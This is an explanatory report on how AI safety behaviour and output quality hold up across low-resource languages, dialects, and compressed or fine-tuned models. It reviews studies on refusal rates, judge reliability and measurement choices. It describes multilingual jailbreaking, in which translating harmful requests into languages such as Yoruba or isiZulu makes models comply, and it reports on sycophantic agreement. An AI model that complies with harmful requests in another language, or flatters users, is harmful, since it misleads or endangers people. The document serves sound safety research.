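# Fragility of AI Safety and Quality in Underrepresented Languages and Dialects

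## Languages, dialects and the changes made to a trained model

A language model is a program that learns to continue and answer text by training on a very large body of it. Most of that text is in English and a handful of other languages, but people use the models in a hundred languages or more. Behaviors a model learns, such as giving correct answers or declining to help with a crime, may fail more easily in the languages and dialects that were scarce in its training text.

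Suppose a company tests a model in English at full precision, which here means storing each of the model's internal numbers in 16 bits. The model answers well and refuses requests for bomb instructions. To make it cheaper to run, the company rounds the numbers to 4 bits each, then releases the result to people who write Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers, or speak African American English, the variety of English many Black Americans grow up speaking. Both the model and the language or dialect now differ from what the company tested.

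Changing only the language of a harmful request can make a model much less likely to refuse it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave three open models the same harmful requests in 23 languages. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92.7% of them in English and 20.8% in Yoruba. Gemma-2-9B refused 97.9% in English and 66.6% in Yoruba. These models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, but models of about this size are the ones people tend to compress and run on their own machines.

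Those figures don't measure the effect of rounding. The Yoruba rate might fall more than the English rate, fall by about the same amount, or hardly change because it is already low. So it helps to separate two quantities. The starting gap is the difference between two languages before anyone changes the model. The added loss is how much more one language loses than the other after the same change to the model. If rounding took English refusal from 90% to 80% and Yoruba refusal from 40% to 25% (invented numbers), the starting gap would be 50 points and the added loss would be 5 points.

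### How a model comes by its behaviour

Developers train a model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining. Developers run text from the web and other sources through the model and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next word slightly better. The model learns grammar, facts and how to translate during this stage. But a pretrained model only continues text, and may follow a question with more questions. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on requests paired with good answers so that it learns to answer.

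Safety training teaches a model to refuse some requests. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual mixture of further training on examples of safe answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and red-teaming. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. In red-teaming, testers attack the model to find where its safety training still fails.

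A model can refuse a request in Yoruba even if its safety training contained no Yoruba. If pretraining has led the model to process a Yoruba sentence much as it processes the English equivalent, refusals learned in English carry over. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer, and it is a large part of why one model is usable in so many languages. But it also means that a refusal in Yoruba may depend on a link between the two languages that nobody trained or tested directly, since most safety research has concentrated on English, as *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) points out.

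The later stages may well draw on a narrower range of languages than the web does. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English-only data makes up 57.4% of the volume on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing datasets. English accounts for 42.1% of web pages. For German, the figures are 0.3% and 5.7%. Hugging Face hosts datasets of every kind, so these shares are only weak evidence about instruction and safety data.

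### How much text each language has

Most estimates start from Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly archives a large part of the web and publishes the share of pages in each language. Many developers take pretraining text from its archives. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been skewed towards English.

Except for Yoruba, the shares below come from a March 2026 crawl, as listed in *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026). The Yoruba figure is from 2023 and comes from *UnifiedCrawl* (Tessema, Kedia and Chung, 2024).

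| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Resource level by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06% | high |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | high |
| Korean | 80 | 0.84% | medium |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | low |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | low |
| Yoruba | 50 | 0.0011% (2023) | low |

Korean and Tagalog have about the same number of speakers, yet Korean has some eighty times as many pages. Burkert and colleagues attribute Tagalog's low share to the Philippine web being mostly in English. The top of the list is fairly stable, with English at 40.58% in the July crawl according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026), but the bottom changes quickly. The number of Igbo pages more than doubled within a month in January 2026, according to the blog post *African languages just hit their highest-ever representation on the web*. Together, the 29 African languages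 that the crawl detected still made up only 0.057% of pages, which was a record high.

The last column of the table follows the cut-offs of Aziz and colleagues. A language with more than 1% of Common Crawl is high-resource, one with 0.1% to 1% is medium-resource, and one with less than 0.1% is low-resource. They use the crawl because developers seldom publish the language mix of a particular model's training data. They call it a coarse proxy, which seems right, because pages vary in length and the software that labels their language probably misses many in non-Latin scripts such as Khmer. Developers also select from the crawl before training a model on it. *Apertus* (2025) reports that, at one step in preparing data for the open model Apertus, the developers kept only the best 10% or 33% of web documents in 20 large languages and sampled the remaining languages at random. Page counts don't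 show this difference in quality selection.

A second scale, which many later studies use, runs from 0 to 5. Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, sorted the world's languages by how much digital material exists for them, both raw text and labelled datasets (text that people have annotated). Level 0 languages have almost none. Level 2 languages have a small set of labelled data and a community of researchers working on them, and level 4 languages have a lot of material. Level 5 languages dominate the web and have attracted heavy investment from industry and governments. *Shoulders of Giants* (2024) counts only seven languages at level 5, even after other researchers had re-sorted the list.

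The two scales can classify the same language differently. Arabic is at level 5, but its share of crawled pages, about 0.65%, makes it only medium-resource on the other scale. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) objects to the older scale's use of Wikipedia to estimate how much raw text a language has, because Wikipedia is often a poor guide, and proposes correcting the levels with Common Crawl sizes. A finding about "low-resource languages" therefore depends partly on how the languages were classified.

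### Why a dialect often has no count

Common Crawl's percentages come from a program that reads each HTML page and assigns it up to three of 160 languages. Common Crawl explains that the published percentages count only the first language the program returns. Thom Vaughan, an engineer at the foundation, notes that the labels are standard international language codes. If the program has no label for a variety, that variety has no percentage of its own, and the program assigns its pages to whichever language they most resemble. A page in African American English most likely adds to the 41% for English, and the statistics don't show how many such pages there are.

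Some varieties, such as Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, do have their own labels in web corpora. Azime and colleagues found that Egyptian Arabic topped the African list on Wikipedia and Moroccan Arabic topped it in FineWeb-2, a large web collection. Whether a variety has its own count depends partly on how text happens to be classified. Better detection would help, and Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (February 2026) introduced a test of how well language-identification programs label real web text in 109 languages.

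Tests also tend to leave out dialects. Burkert and colleagues, for example, included a language in their benchmark only if it had a widely accepted standard variety (the form that most published text uses) and not too much dialect variation around it. This is sensible for a grammar test, because people must agree on what counts as an error. But a researcher who suspects that scarce data makes models fragile in African American English has no figure for the amount of data and often no ready-made test.

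### What can change after training

A disturbance is any change to a model or its input after the model has learned a behaviour. Some disturbances make the model smaller, some give it new skills, and others change its input, as when somebody writes in a different language.

- Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 at 4 bits, where each stored number can take only 16 different values. Some methods decide how to round with the help of calibration data, a small sample of text, so the language of that sample may matter.
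- Pruning sets some of the weights to zero or removes whole parts of the model. The developer needs a rule for picking the weights that matter least, and a weight that hardly affects English output could still matter for Yoruba.
- Distillation trains a smaller or different model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. The new model learns from whatever texts the developer ran through the old one. If those contained no refusals in Yoruba, the new model has to get there by transfer again.
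- Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one job. A cheap and popular method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of added ones. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, show that even entirely harmless examples can make a model readier to comply with harmful requests.
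- Shifted input leaves the model as it was. The user asks for the same thing in another language or dialect, or mixes two languages in one sentence, as speakers of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin often do with English.

Developers often combine compression and fine-tuning, and doing so does not always make a model worse. Tessema and colleagues quantized a multilingual model with 4.5 billion weights and then fine-tuned it on Amharic web text with LoRA. Its perplexity in Amharic, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, fell from 35.6 to 19.6. Speakers of small languages are often the people who most need compression and fine-tuning, because they have little money for hardware and no model built for them.

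### Loss of quality and loss of safety

A model can lose ability in a language, so that it misinterprets questions and writes nonsense. It can also interpret a harmful request correctly and fulfil it. Only the second failure is a loss of safety behaviour in the narrow sense, but the first can also hurt someone, for example through a wrong answer about a medicine.

Refusal rates alone do not separate a model's safety from its ability to understand a language. Anyanwu and colleagues put 400 harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin and had native speakers score each response for harmfulness, helpfulness and comprehension. In Yoruba, some models refused almost nothing, but many of their responses were harmless because the models had misunderstood the request. Such a model looks unsafe by its refusal rate but safe by its number of harmful answers, and an update that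 improved its Yoruba would change both impressions.

A study can also overstate a model's safety if it reports only how often the model refuses harmful requests. In the tests by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, about twice the rate of Llama-3.1-8B, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones. In English, it refused 89.5% of harmful requests and 0.4% of harmless ones. Its refusals in Yoruba therefore had very little to do with whether a request was harmful.

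A loss of general knowledge does not reliably predict a loss of safety. Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned small models on harmless data in nine languages, then compared changes in a general knowledge score with changes in compliance with harmful English requests. The two rose together for Gemma-3-1B, but for Llama-3.2-1B compliance rose while the knowledge score fell. A developer who checks that a compressed or fine-tuned model still answers exam questions therefore learns little about whether it still refuses harmful requests.

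### The hypothesis in its strong and weak forms

Scarce data could make a model's behaviour fragile, because what it learned from few examples may depend on finer details of its weights, which crude changes would destroy first. However, if a model handles Yoruba largely with the same internal machinery as English, damage to that machinery should harm performance in both languages.

The strong form of the hypothesis holds that a language with less training text than another always loses more points under the same disturbance, whatever the model, the method and the skill. One clean counterexample refutes this. The weak form holds that languages with less data lose more on average, other things being equal. Those things must include at least the model, the method, the script, how closely the language resembles a larger one, and how well the model did in the language before the disturbance. A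 single exception does not refute the weak form, and testing it takes many languages.

Across more than 50 models, Burkert and colleagues found that translation quality rises with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl (a correlation of 0.86), and that the penalty for small languages shrinks from one release to the next. This is strong evidence about starting gaps, but it doesn't show how much quality those languages would lose if someone quantized the models or changed them in other ways.

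The strong form of the hypothesis already has a possible counterexample for shifted input. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested factual knowledge about Nigeria, Britain and the United States in English and four languages of Nigeria. Averaged over models, accuracy was highest in English, followed by Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Pidgin lost the least accuracy relative to English even though it has the fewest Wikipedia articles of the four, about 1,600. One explanation is that Pidgin derives much of its vocabulary from English, so a model can draw largely on English training data to process it, and the article count understates how much useful text there was. This is plausible, but it weakens the hypothesis as a prediction. If researchers adjust a language's "effective" amount of data after seeing how well it held up, no result could count against the hypothesis, so they need to fix a measure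 of resemblance to English beforehand.

The same study shows why the other conditions matter. When questions were asked in Yoruba instead of English, scores fell by 22 to 24 points on questions about Britain and the United States but by only 9 on questions about Nigeria, where scores were already low in English and had less room to fall. The drop also varied widely between models. On the British and American questions, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all of their knowledge when asked in a Nigerian language, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 kept about a third, even though the same small amount of Yoruba text was available on the web to all of their developers.

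## How to measure fragility, and how the measure can change the answer

Measuring the added loss takes four numbers: the score in the low-resource language before and after the change to the model, and the same two scores in the high-resource language. The added loss is a difference of differences:

(low after − low before) − (high after − high before)

For the invented Yoruba and English refusal rates used earlier, the formula gives (25 − 40) − (80 − 90) = −5 points. The result is negative because refusal fell further in Yoruba. With error rates, which rise as performance gets worse, a positive result would show the larger loss in Yoruba.

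The subtraction removes any difference between the tests that stays constant. If the Yoruba test questions are harder than the English ones, the starting gap is wrong, but the added loss may still be about right. The formula doesn't specify how to express each change, and that choice can reverse the answer.

### One example in several measures

In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) compressed Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognition models, and counted errors by accent. Their basic measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. When they stored the weights of a small model, whisper-base, in 4 bits with the HQQ method, the rate rose from 9.6% to 12.3% for Canadian speakers and from 24.9% to 27.8% for speakers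 with African accents.

| Measure | Canadian | African | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in points | +2.7 | +2.9 | African |
| Relative change in errors | +28% | +12% | Canadian |
| Relative change in accuracy | −3.0% | −3.9% | African |
| Change in log-odds of an error | +0.28 | +0.15 | Canadian |

In percentage points, the difference of differences is 2.9 − 2.7 = 0.2, so African speakers lose slightly more. Relative change divides each rise in the error rate by the rate it started from, and by that measure Canadian speakers lose more than twice as much. But the result also depends on whether one counts errors or accuracy (100% minus the error rate). In the same transcripts, the relative loss of accuracy is larger for African speakers.

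Log-odds avoid this problem. The odds of an error are p/(1 − p), where p is the error rate, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Counting successes instead of errors only flips the sign. But log-odds are defined only for rates between 0 and 100%, and a word error rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. Ginjala and colleagues got 194% in one failed pruning attempt. So the last row of the table is an illustration, and log-odds are better suited to refusal rates.

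A fifth measure, the worst-to-best ratio, divides the highest error rate among the groups by the lowest. Compression lowers it from 2.59 to 2.26 for these two groups. By this measure the model became fairer, although it got worse for both groups.

The right measure depends on the question. Percentage points matter to people who correct transcripts, because every extra error takes time to fix, whatever the starting rate. Ginjala and colleagues convert error rates into seconds of correction per minute of speech, which expresses points in a unit that is easier to picture. Relative change in errors suits an engineer who wants to know whether compression multiplies the errors a group already had. Log-odds help compare refusal rates across many languages that start at very different levels. The worst-to-best ratio describes inequality at one moment and is a poor measure of damage.

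The invented refusal rates also give opposite answers depending on the measure. The refusal rate falls more in Yoruba in percentage points (15 against 10), but more in English in log-odds (0.81 against 0.69). The share of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse doubles in English, from 10% to 20%, and rises by only a quarter in Yoruba, from 60% to 75%. Because the choice of measure partly determines the conclusion, a study should report all four original rates.

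The Whisper comparison also uses a small sample, with 116 Canadian clips and 53 African ones. If a clip has about ten words, a difference of 0.2 points in the African group is about one word. The sample is too small to show which group lost more in points.

### Floors and ceilings

A refusal rate that is already near zero cannot fall much. In the tests by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B refused 89.5% of harmful requests in English and 4.4% in Amharic. The model had no safety behaviour in Amharic to lose, since it also refused 5.4% of harmless requests. Yet if compression destroyed refusal completely, English would lose 89.5 points and Amharic only 4.4, so Amharic would look far more robust. Measuring relative change instead doesn't help much, because 4.4% of the 572 harmful prompts is about 25 refusals, and losing a dozen of them would count as a halving.

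The floor for a score isn't always zero. Aziz and colleagues altered their models' internal activity to restore refusal, then used Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many languages, to check that the models had kept their general knowledge. The scores hardly moved. But in the four low-resource languages the exam covers, the models had scored only 23% to 35% beforehand, and guessing among four options gives 25%. Models that close to guessing have little knowledge to lose, so their scores had little room to fall.

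A ceiling effect can hide damage in English. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests in English may do so by a wide margin, so compression can weaken its tendency to refuse without changing any answers. In a language where the model refused by only a narrow margin, the same weakening would change many answers. A larger percentage-point drop in that language may therefore come from the narrower margin before compression, even if compression did the same internal damage in both languages.

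The best cases for testing the hypothesis are languages where the refusal rate has room to rise or fall, such as Amharic in Gemma-2-9B, where the model refused 72.7% of harmful requests. But choosing such cases leaves out the models and languages that start with the lowest refusal rates, where the practical danger may be greatest.

### Prompts and answers that change in translation

Most multilingual safety tests translate English prompts, often by machine. A bad translation may remove the harmful request, and the model's harmless answer is then scored as a pass.

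In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) argue that poor translation made the models they tested look safe. They ran harmful conversations of several turns on seven commercial models. With machine-translated prompts, 45.7% of conversations in isiXhosa and 49.1% in isiZulu produced harmful answers, compared with 72.7% in English. When native speakers corrected the opening prompt and continued the conversation themselves, the isiXhosa and isiZulu rates rose by 12.3 and 12.7 percentage points, respectively.

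The difference of differences doesn't support that conclusion. The rate rose by 15.3 points when people took over the English conversations, which needed no translation. People can adapt to a model's replies, unlike a fixed script, and they tested only three of the seven models. The models' higher rates of unrelated and garbled answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu are better evidence for the translation explanation.

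Sometimes bad translation explains only a small part of a gap. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models a tool for fetching web pages and measured how often they used it on harmful requests. On average, the models used it 27.5 percentage points more often for requests in Igbo than for those in English. When the researchers kept only the translations that passed their strictest check, the gap was still 23.3 points.

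The usual quick check on a translated prompt is to translate it back into English and compare it with the original. Aziz and colleagues got similarity scores of 88 or more out of 100 in every language this way, with Khmer lowest. They acknowledge that such scores don't show whether a prompt reads naturally or whether people in another culture would consider it equally harmful. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of the second problem from a joint test by government AI safety institutes. The Cantonese annotators judged answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and in that setting some of the prompts no longer tested malicious use.

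Researchers who can't read a language often translate the answers into English before scoring them, which adds another source of error. Nawal and colleagues scored answers in lower-resource languages both in the original language and in English translation. The two labels matched for 72.4% to 94.7% of answers, depending on the language and experiment. At the low end, translation changed more than a quarter of the labels, which could easily hide an added loss of a few points.

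### Judges that misread answers

Studies with tens of thousands of answers usually use another language model to label them. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label whether each answer was a refusal, then had people check 600 answers, 100 in each of their six low-resource languages. The human and model labels matched for 92.5% of these answers. Of the 45 disagreements, 32 were false refusals, which the model labeled as refusals but the person didn't, and 13 were refusals that the model missed.

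Agreement of 92.5% overstates the raters' reliability, because most answers weren't refusals and two careless raters would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Given how often each side used each label, chance alone would produce 64.8% agreement. Kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance: (92.5 − 64.8) / (100 − 64.8) = 0.787, which is good but not excellent.

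The judge counted 24.3% of the sample as refusals and human annotators counted 21.2%, so the models were probably a little less safe in these languages than the published rates suggest. The annotators' agreement with the judge ranged from 88% in Burmese to 97% in Swahili. The audit contained no English answers, so we can't tell whether the judge makes the same errors in English. The annotators had machine translations beside the original answers, so their labels aren't wholly independent of translation either.

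The difference of differences cancels a judge's bias only if that bias stays constant when the model changes. If quantization made Yoruba answers clumsier and the judge misread clumsy answers more often, part of the measured added loss would be the judge's error.

Changing the judge can also make a starting gap much larger or smaller. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92.7% of harmful requests in English and 50.5% in Korean when GPT-4o-mini labeled the answers. When Aziz and colleagues instead used PolyGuard, a model built to detect unsafe content, the rates became 97.2% and 95.6%, and the gap shrank from 42 points to less than 2. Most of the gap remained with a third judge, Qwen3Guard. One possible reason for the differences is that the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to count an answer as a non-refusal if it gave any of the requested content, even after a warning, and other judges may be more lenient toward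 such answers.

Studies differ on whether judges do worst in the languages with the least data. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that judges agreed less with native speakers in its lower-resource African languages. In the joint test, however, Vij and colleagues found the most disagreement in Japanese (18.9% of answers), followed by Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%), while Kiswahili stayed at or below 5%. Disagreement arose most often because the judge passed an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful content.

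Agreement between the judge and people also depends on how fine the labels are. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports agreement of 0.81 to 0.84 in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi when the only labels were safe and unsafe, and lower agreement with finer labels. *IndicSafe* (2026), which used four labels on 3,000 answers, reports an average kappa of 0.63 across languages.

Comparing kappas between languages is risky, because kappa drops when nearly all the answers have the same label. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, had pairs of annotators check translations in 38 languages. Raw agreement was 90.2% and kappa only 0.725, but Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided labels, was 0.884. In a language where a model refuses almost nothing, a low kappa may therefore be weak evidence that annotators disagree.

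Few studies take all these precautions. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used model judges for several languages or for low-resource ones, and found that researchers tended to trust the judges too much and usually relied on a single judge. The institutes' follow-up exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), used two judges.

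### Nonsense answers and the need for a comprehension test

A garbled answer is neither a refusal nor harmful help, but a study that uses yes/no labels must still classify it. The judge used by Aziz and colleagues had instructions to count garbled answers as non-refusals, which makes a confused model look unsafe. The main judge used by Nawal and colleagues counted any answer without harmful help as non-harmful, which makes the same model look safe.

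Akinode and colleagues avoided the problem by adding a third label, "deflected", for answers that miss the point. In English, GPT-3.5 fulfilled 39.9% of harmful requests, refused 56.3% and deflected 3.8%. In African languages it fulfilled 38.1%, refused 17.8% and deflected 44.1%. Someone who looked only at refusals would conclude that safety had collapsed, even though language made almost no difference to how often the model gave harmful answers. In the much newer GPT-5.2, deflections rose only from 3.5% to 7.6%, but the small and compressed models that people run themselves may well behave more like GPT-3.5.

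Merging labels can change whether a result is statistically significant. In single-prompt tests, Marx and Dunaiski found a significant association between language and type of answer when they labelled harmful, harmless and unrelated answers separately (p < 0.001), but not when they merged harmless and unrelated answers (p = 0.089). *The Language Barrier* (2024) had already made a similar distinction, reporting the share of harmful answers alongside a "following rate", the share of answers that were relevant to the request.

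Shah and colleagues did not use free-form answers. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. For each prompt, they wrote one reply that agreed and one that disagreed, then checked which one the model gave the higher average probability per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Because the model doesn't have to write a reply, it can't produce a garbled one. However, the test measures a preference between two fixed texts, and the model might not give a user either of them.

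Ordinary refusal tests should report at least two other measures alongside the harmful refusal rate. One is the refusal rate on harmless requests. When Aziz and colleagues adapted AdaSteer, an existing method for strengthening refusal, to Llama-3.1-8B, harmful refusal in Amharic rose from 9.8% to 93.2%, but harmless refusal also rose, from 7.0% to 84.2%. The difference between the two rates, a rough measure of how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart, rose only from 2.8 to 9.0 percentage points.

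The other companion measure is a comprehension test, because neither refusal rate shows whether the model understood the request. Nawal and colleagues asked models to summarize, in English, the aim of each harmful request. Their four smallest models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, succeeded on 99.2% of English requests but on only 10.0% to 48.4% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Another model sorted these four models' non-harmful answers and classified 70.1% as real refusals in English and 23.3% in Lao. People didn't check that sorting, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the contrast is large.

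Calculating refusal rates only on requests that the model understood can distort a comparison when the change under study itself affects comprehension. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) uses this calculation only as a secondary check for that reason. Its prompts were partly in English and partly in Spanish or Chinese, and the restriction changed an estimated effect of 5.3 points in both languages to 4.6 in Spanish, where it was no longer statistically significant, and 6.0 in Chinese. The problem would be worse with compression. Keeping only the requests that a compressed model still understands removes the ones on which compression did the most damage, and if more of these are in Yoruba than in English, the two languages are no longer compared on the same requests.

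## Refusal of harmful requests when only the language changes

The simplest test of fragility changes only the language of the request. A tester translates requests that the model refuses in English into a language such as Khmer or Hausa, then counts the refusals again. The difference is the baseline gap between the two languages, before any damage from compression or fine-tuning.

### Refusal rates by amount of web text

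Aziz and colleagues tested 23 languages, of which ten are high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource by share of Common Crawl. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused, averaged over the languages in each group. The last column gives the percentage of harmless requests refused in the low-resource group.

| Model | High | Medium | Low | Harmless, low |
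|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 9.8 |

Average refusal of harmful requests falls by 9 points between the high- and medium-resource groups, then by another 35 points in the low-resource group. Refusal of harmless requests rises from about 1% to 9.8%, so the models distinguish less well between the two kinds of request. Much of that rise comes from Yoruba. Without it, refusal of harmless requests in the low-resource group is 6.5%, while refusal of harmful ones stays at 43.9%. In the other five languages, the models usually fail by answering harmful requests rather than by refusing harmless ones.

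The choice of model matters about as much as the language group. Gemma's and Qwen's refusal rates differ by 8 points in English and by more than 40 points in the low-resource group. Llama refused 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language, while Gemma refused a larger share in five of the six low-resource languages. The languages with the lowest refusal rates also differ by model. Among the low-resource languages, Gemma refused most often in Swahili (86.2%), where Qwen had its second-lowest rate (22.9%). *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar spread across seven open models, with the average share of harmful requests that succeeded in low-resource languages ranging from 1.16% to 37.22%.

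In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) used a different judge and found much the same decline in refusals across languages. They translated 385 harmful requests into 18 languages, sorted into four tiers, and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, which is designed for multilingual use. Under plain translation, Llama failed to refuse about 8% of requests in the top tier and over 70% in the bottom two. In the lowest tier, which includes Yoruba, Zulu and Scottish Gaelic, the failure rate was near 80% for Llama, 55% for Qwen and 35% for Aya.

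They describe a sharp break between the second and third tiers, but Llama failed to refuse only 15% of requests in Hindi, a third-tier language. They counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. Their automatic filter removed answers that were in the wrong language or only a few characters long, but it couldn't catch fluent answers that didn't address the request, so the figures overstate how much harmful help the models gave.

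Refusal rates also depend heavily on what the requests are about. Most of the numbers above come from blunt requests for help with obvious crimes. In a side test, Aziz and colleagues ran their three models on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages of Indonesia. Gemma refused 14.9% of them, Llama 16.2% and Qwen 6.0%. The set includes subtler harms such as privacy leaks and misleading information, and the researchers had no matching English prompts, so the test can't show how much of the low refusal is due to language. Even so, Gemma's 70.3% does not represent its refusal rate for harmful requests in low-resource languages generally.

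### Cultural wording in African languages

A translated prompt may be something no speaker of the language would write. Two studies from 2026 used prompts adapted to local usage to try to avoid this.

In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) tested Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four Nigerian languages. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about 2 million speakers and almost no presence in language research. Faruna attributes this ranking to the amount of training data in each language.

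The study's design can't show how language alone affects refusal. Each language had only 14 requests, so one answer moves the refusal rate by 7 percentage points, more than the difference between Yoruba and Igbo. The English requests were direct, while the others had a cultural or historical framing, so the language and the framing changed together. The program that counted refusals searched for English phrases such as "cannot assist", so it would usually have counted a refusal written in Hausa as compliance.

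Faruna also proposes a score for the share of the English refusal rate that is lost in another language, defined as 1 minus the ratio of that language's refusal rate to the English rate. For Igala, this formula gives 1 − 35/90 = 0.61, but the published value is 0.55, which is the difference between the two rates (0.90 − 0.35).

A larger test of the same model gives a reason to doubt the size of the drop. Nawal and colleagues gave models a tool for fetching web pages and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash used it on 39.5% of harmful requests in English and 48.0% in Igbo. Fetching a page differs from answering a request, but the difference between languages was 8.5 points across 296 translated requests, compared with 40 points across Faruna's 14.

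Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, separated the effect of cultural wording from that of language. They machine-translated a set of harmful English requests into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the translations. The same speakers then rewrote each request with the idioms and local context that people in their communities would use, keeping the harmful aim the same. The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on both versions.

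The researchers considered model judges too unreliable in these languages to score the answers, so they calculated how likely each model was to produce a refusal phrase from a standard list, in English or in the language of the request. The average probability was 1.05% for literal translations and 1.15% for adapted ones. In Hausa it was 3.57% and 3.95%, and in the other three languages it stayed below 0.25%. The probability was slightly higher with adapted wording than with literal translation for Llama, and slightly lower for Mistral.

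Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models fail to refuse in over 98.8% of cases, but this doesn't follow, because a model can refuse in many ways that aren't on a short list of phrases. When Aziz and colleagues judged whole answers, Llama-3.1-8B refused 38.6% of harmful requests in Swahili. Comparing the two wordings is more useful, because any phrases missing from the list are missing for both. The comparison shows no consistent effect of cultural wording, but this is weak evidence because the refusal probabilities are so close to zero that they could barely fall.

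Native speakers also read the answers. Mistral gave at least one coherent, grammatical Swahili answer that complied with a harmful request, which is a clear safety failure. But many other answers were repetitive, copied the prompt or switched languages. Qwen2.5 sometimes replied to Amharic prompts in Chinese or Japanese.

### Agreeing with the user

The multilingual test of sycophancy by Shah and colleagues suggests that other behaviors hold up no better than refusal when the language changes, so the problem may not be specific to safety training. The table shows how often each model preferred the agreeing reply across 33 topics and 38 languages.

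| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | "Zero-shot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The study calls five languages "zero-shot" because they are almost absent from instruction data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Its labels differ from the ones used so far. Shah and colleagues class Hindi as low-resource, while Aziz and colleagues class it as medium-resource and Khmer and Burmese as low-resource. The last column is therefore more comparable to the low-resource results on refusal.

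All six models do worst in that column, but two of them get barely any worse in the middle one. Sarvam-M, which its developers specialized for Indian languages, is slightly less sycophantic there, but its sycophancy rate rises to 56.8% in languages it wasn't built for. This is good evidence that a developer can close the gap for chosen languages, and that doing so may not help other languages.

Because the test offers two fixed replies, a model with no preference would pick the agreeing one about 50% of the time. Mistral's rise from 28.0% to 57.2% mostly means that it lost its preference for the disagreeing reply. Shah and colleagues describe this as models defaulting to agreement. That description is too strong for the averages but fits better on topics such as illegal activities and drugs, where several models picked the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time in languages like Khmer and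 Lao.

Sycophancy rose about as much on safety-critical topics as on neutral ones. Between the high-resource and zero-shot groups, Qwen's sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on safety-critical topics and 18.2 points on neutral ones such as technology. For the other models, the two increases also differed by a few points in either direction. This looks more like a general loss of the ability to tell the two replies apart than a failure confined to safety training.

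### From 2023 to the present

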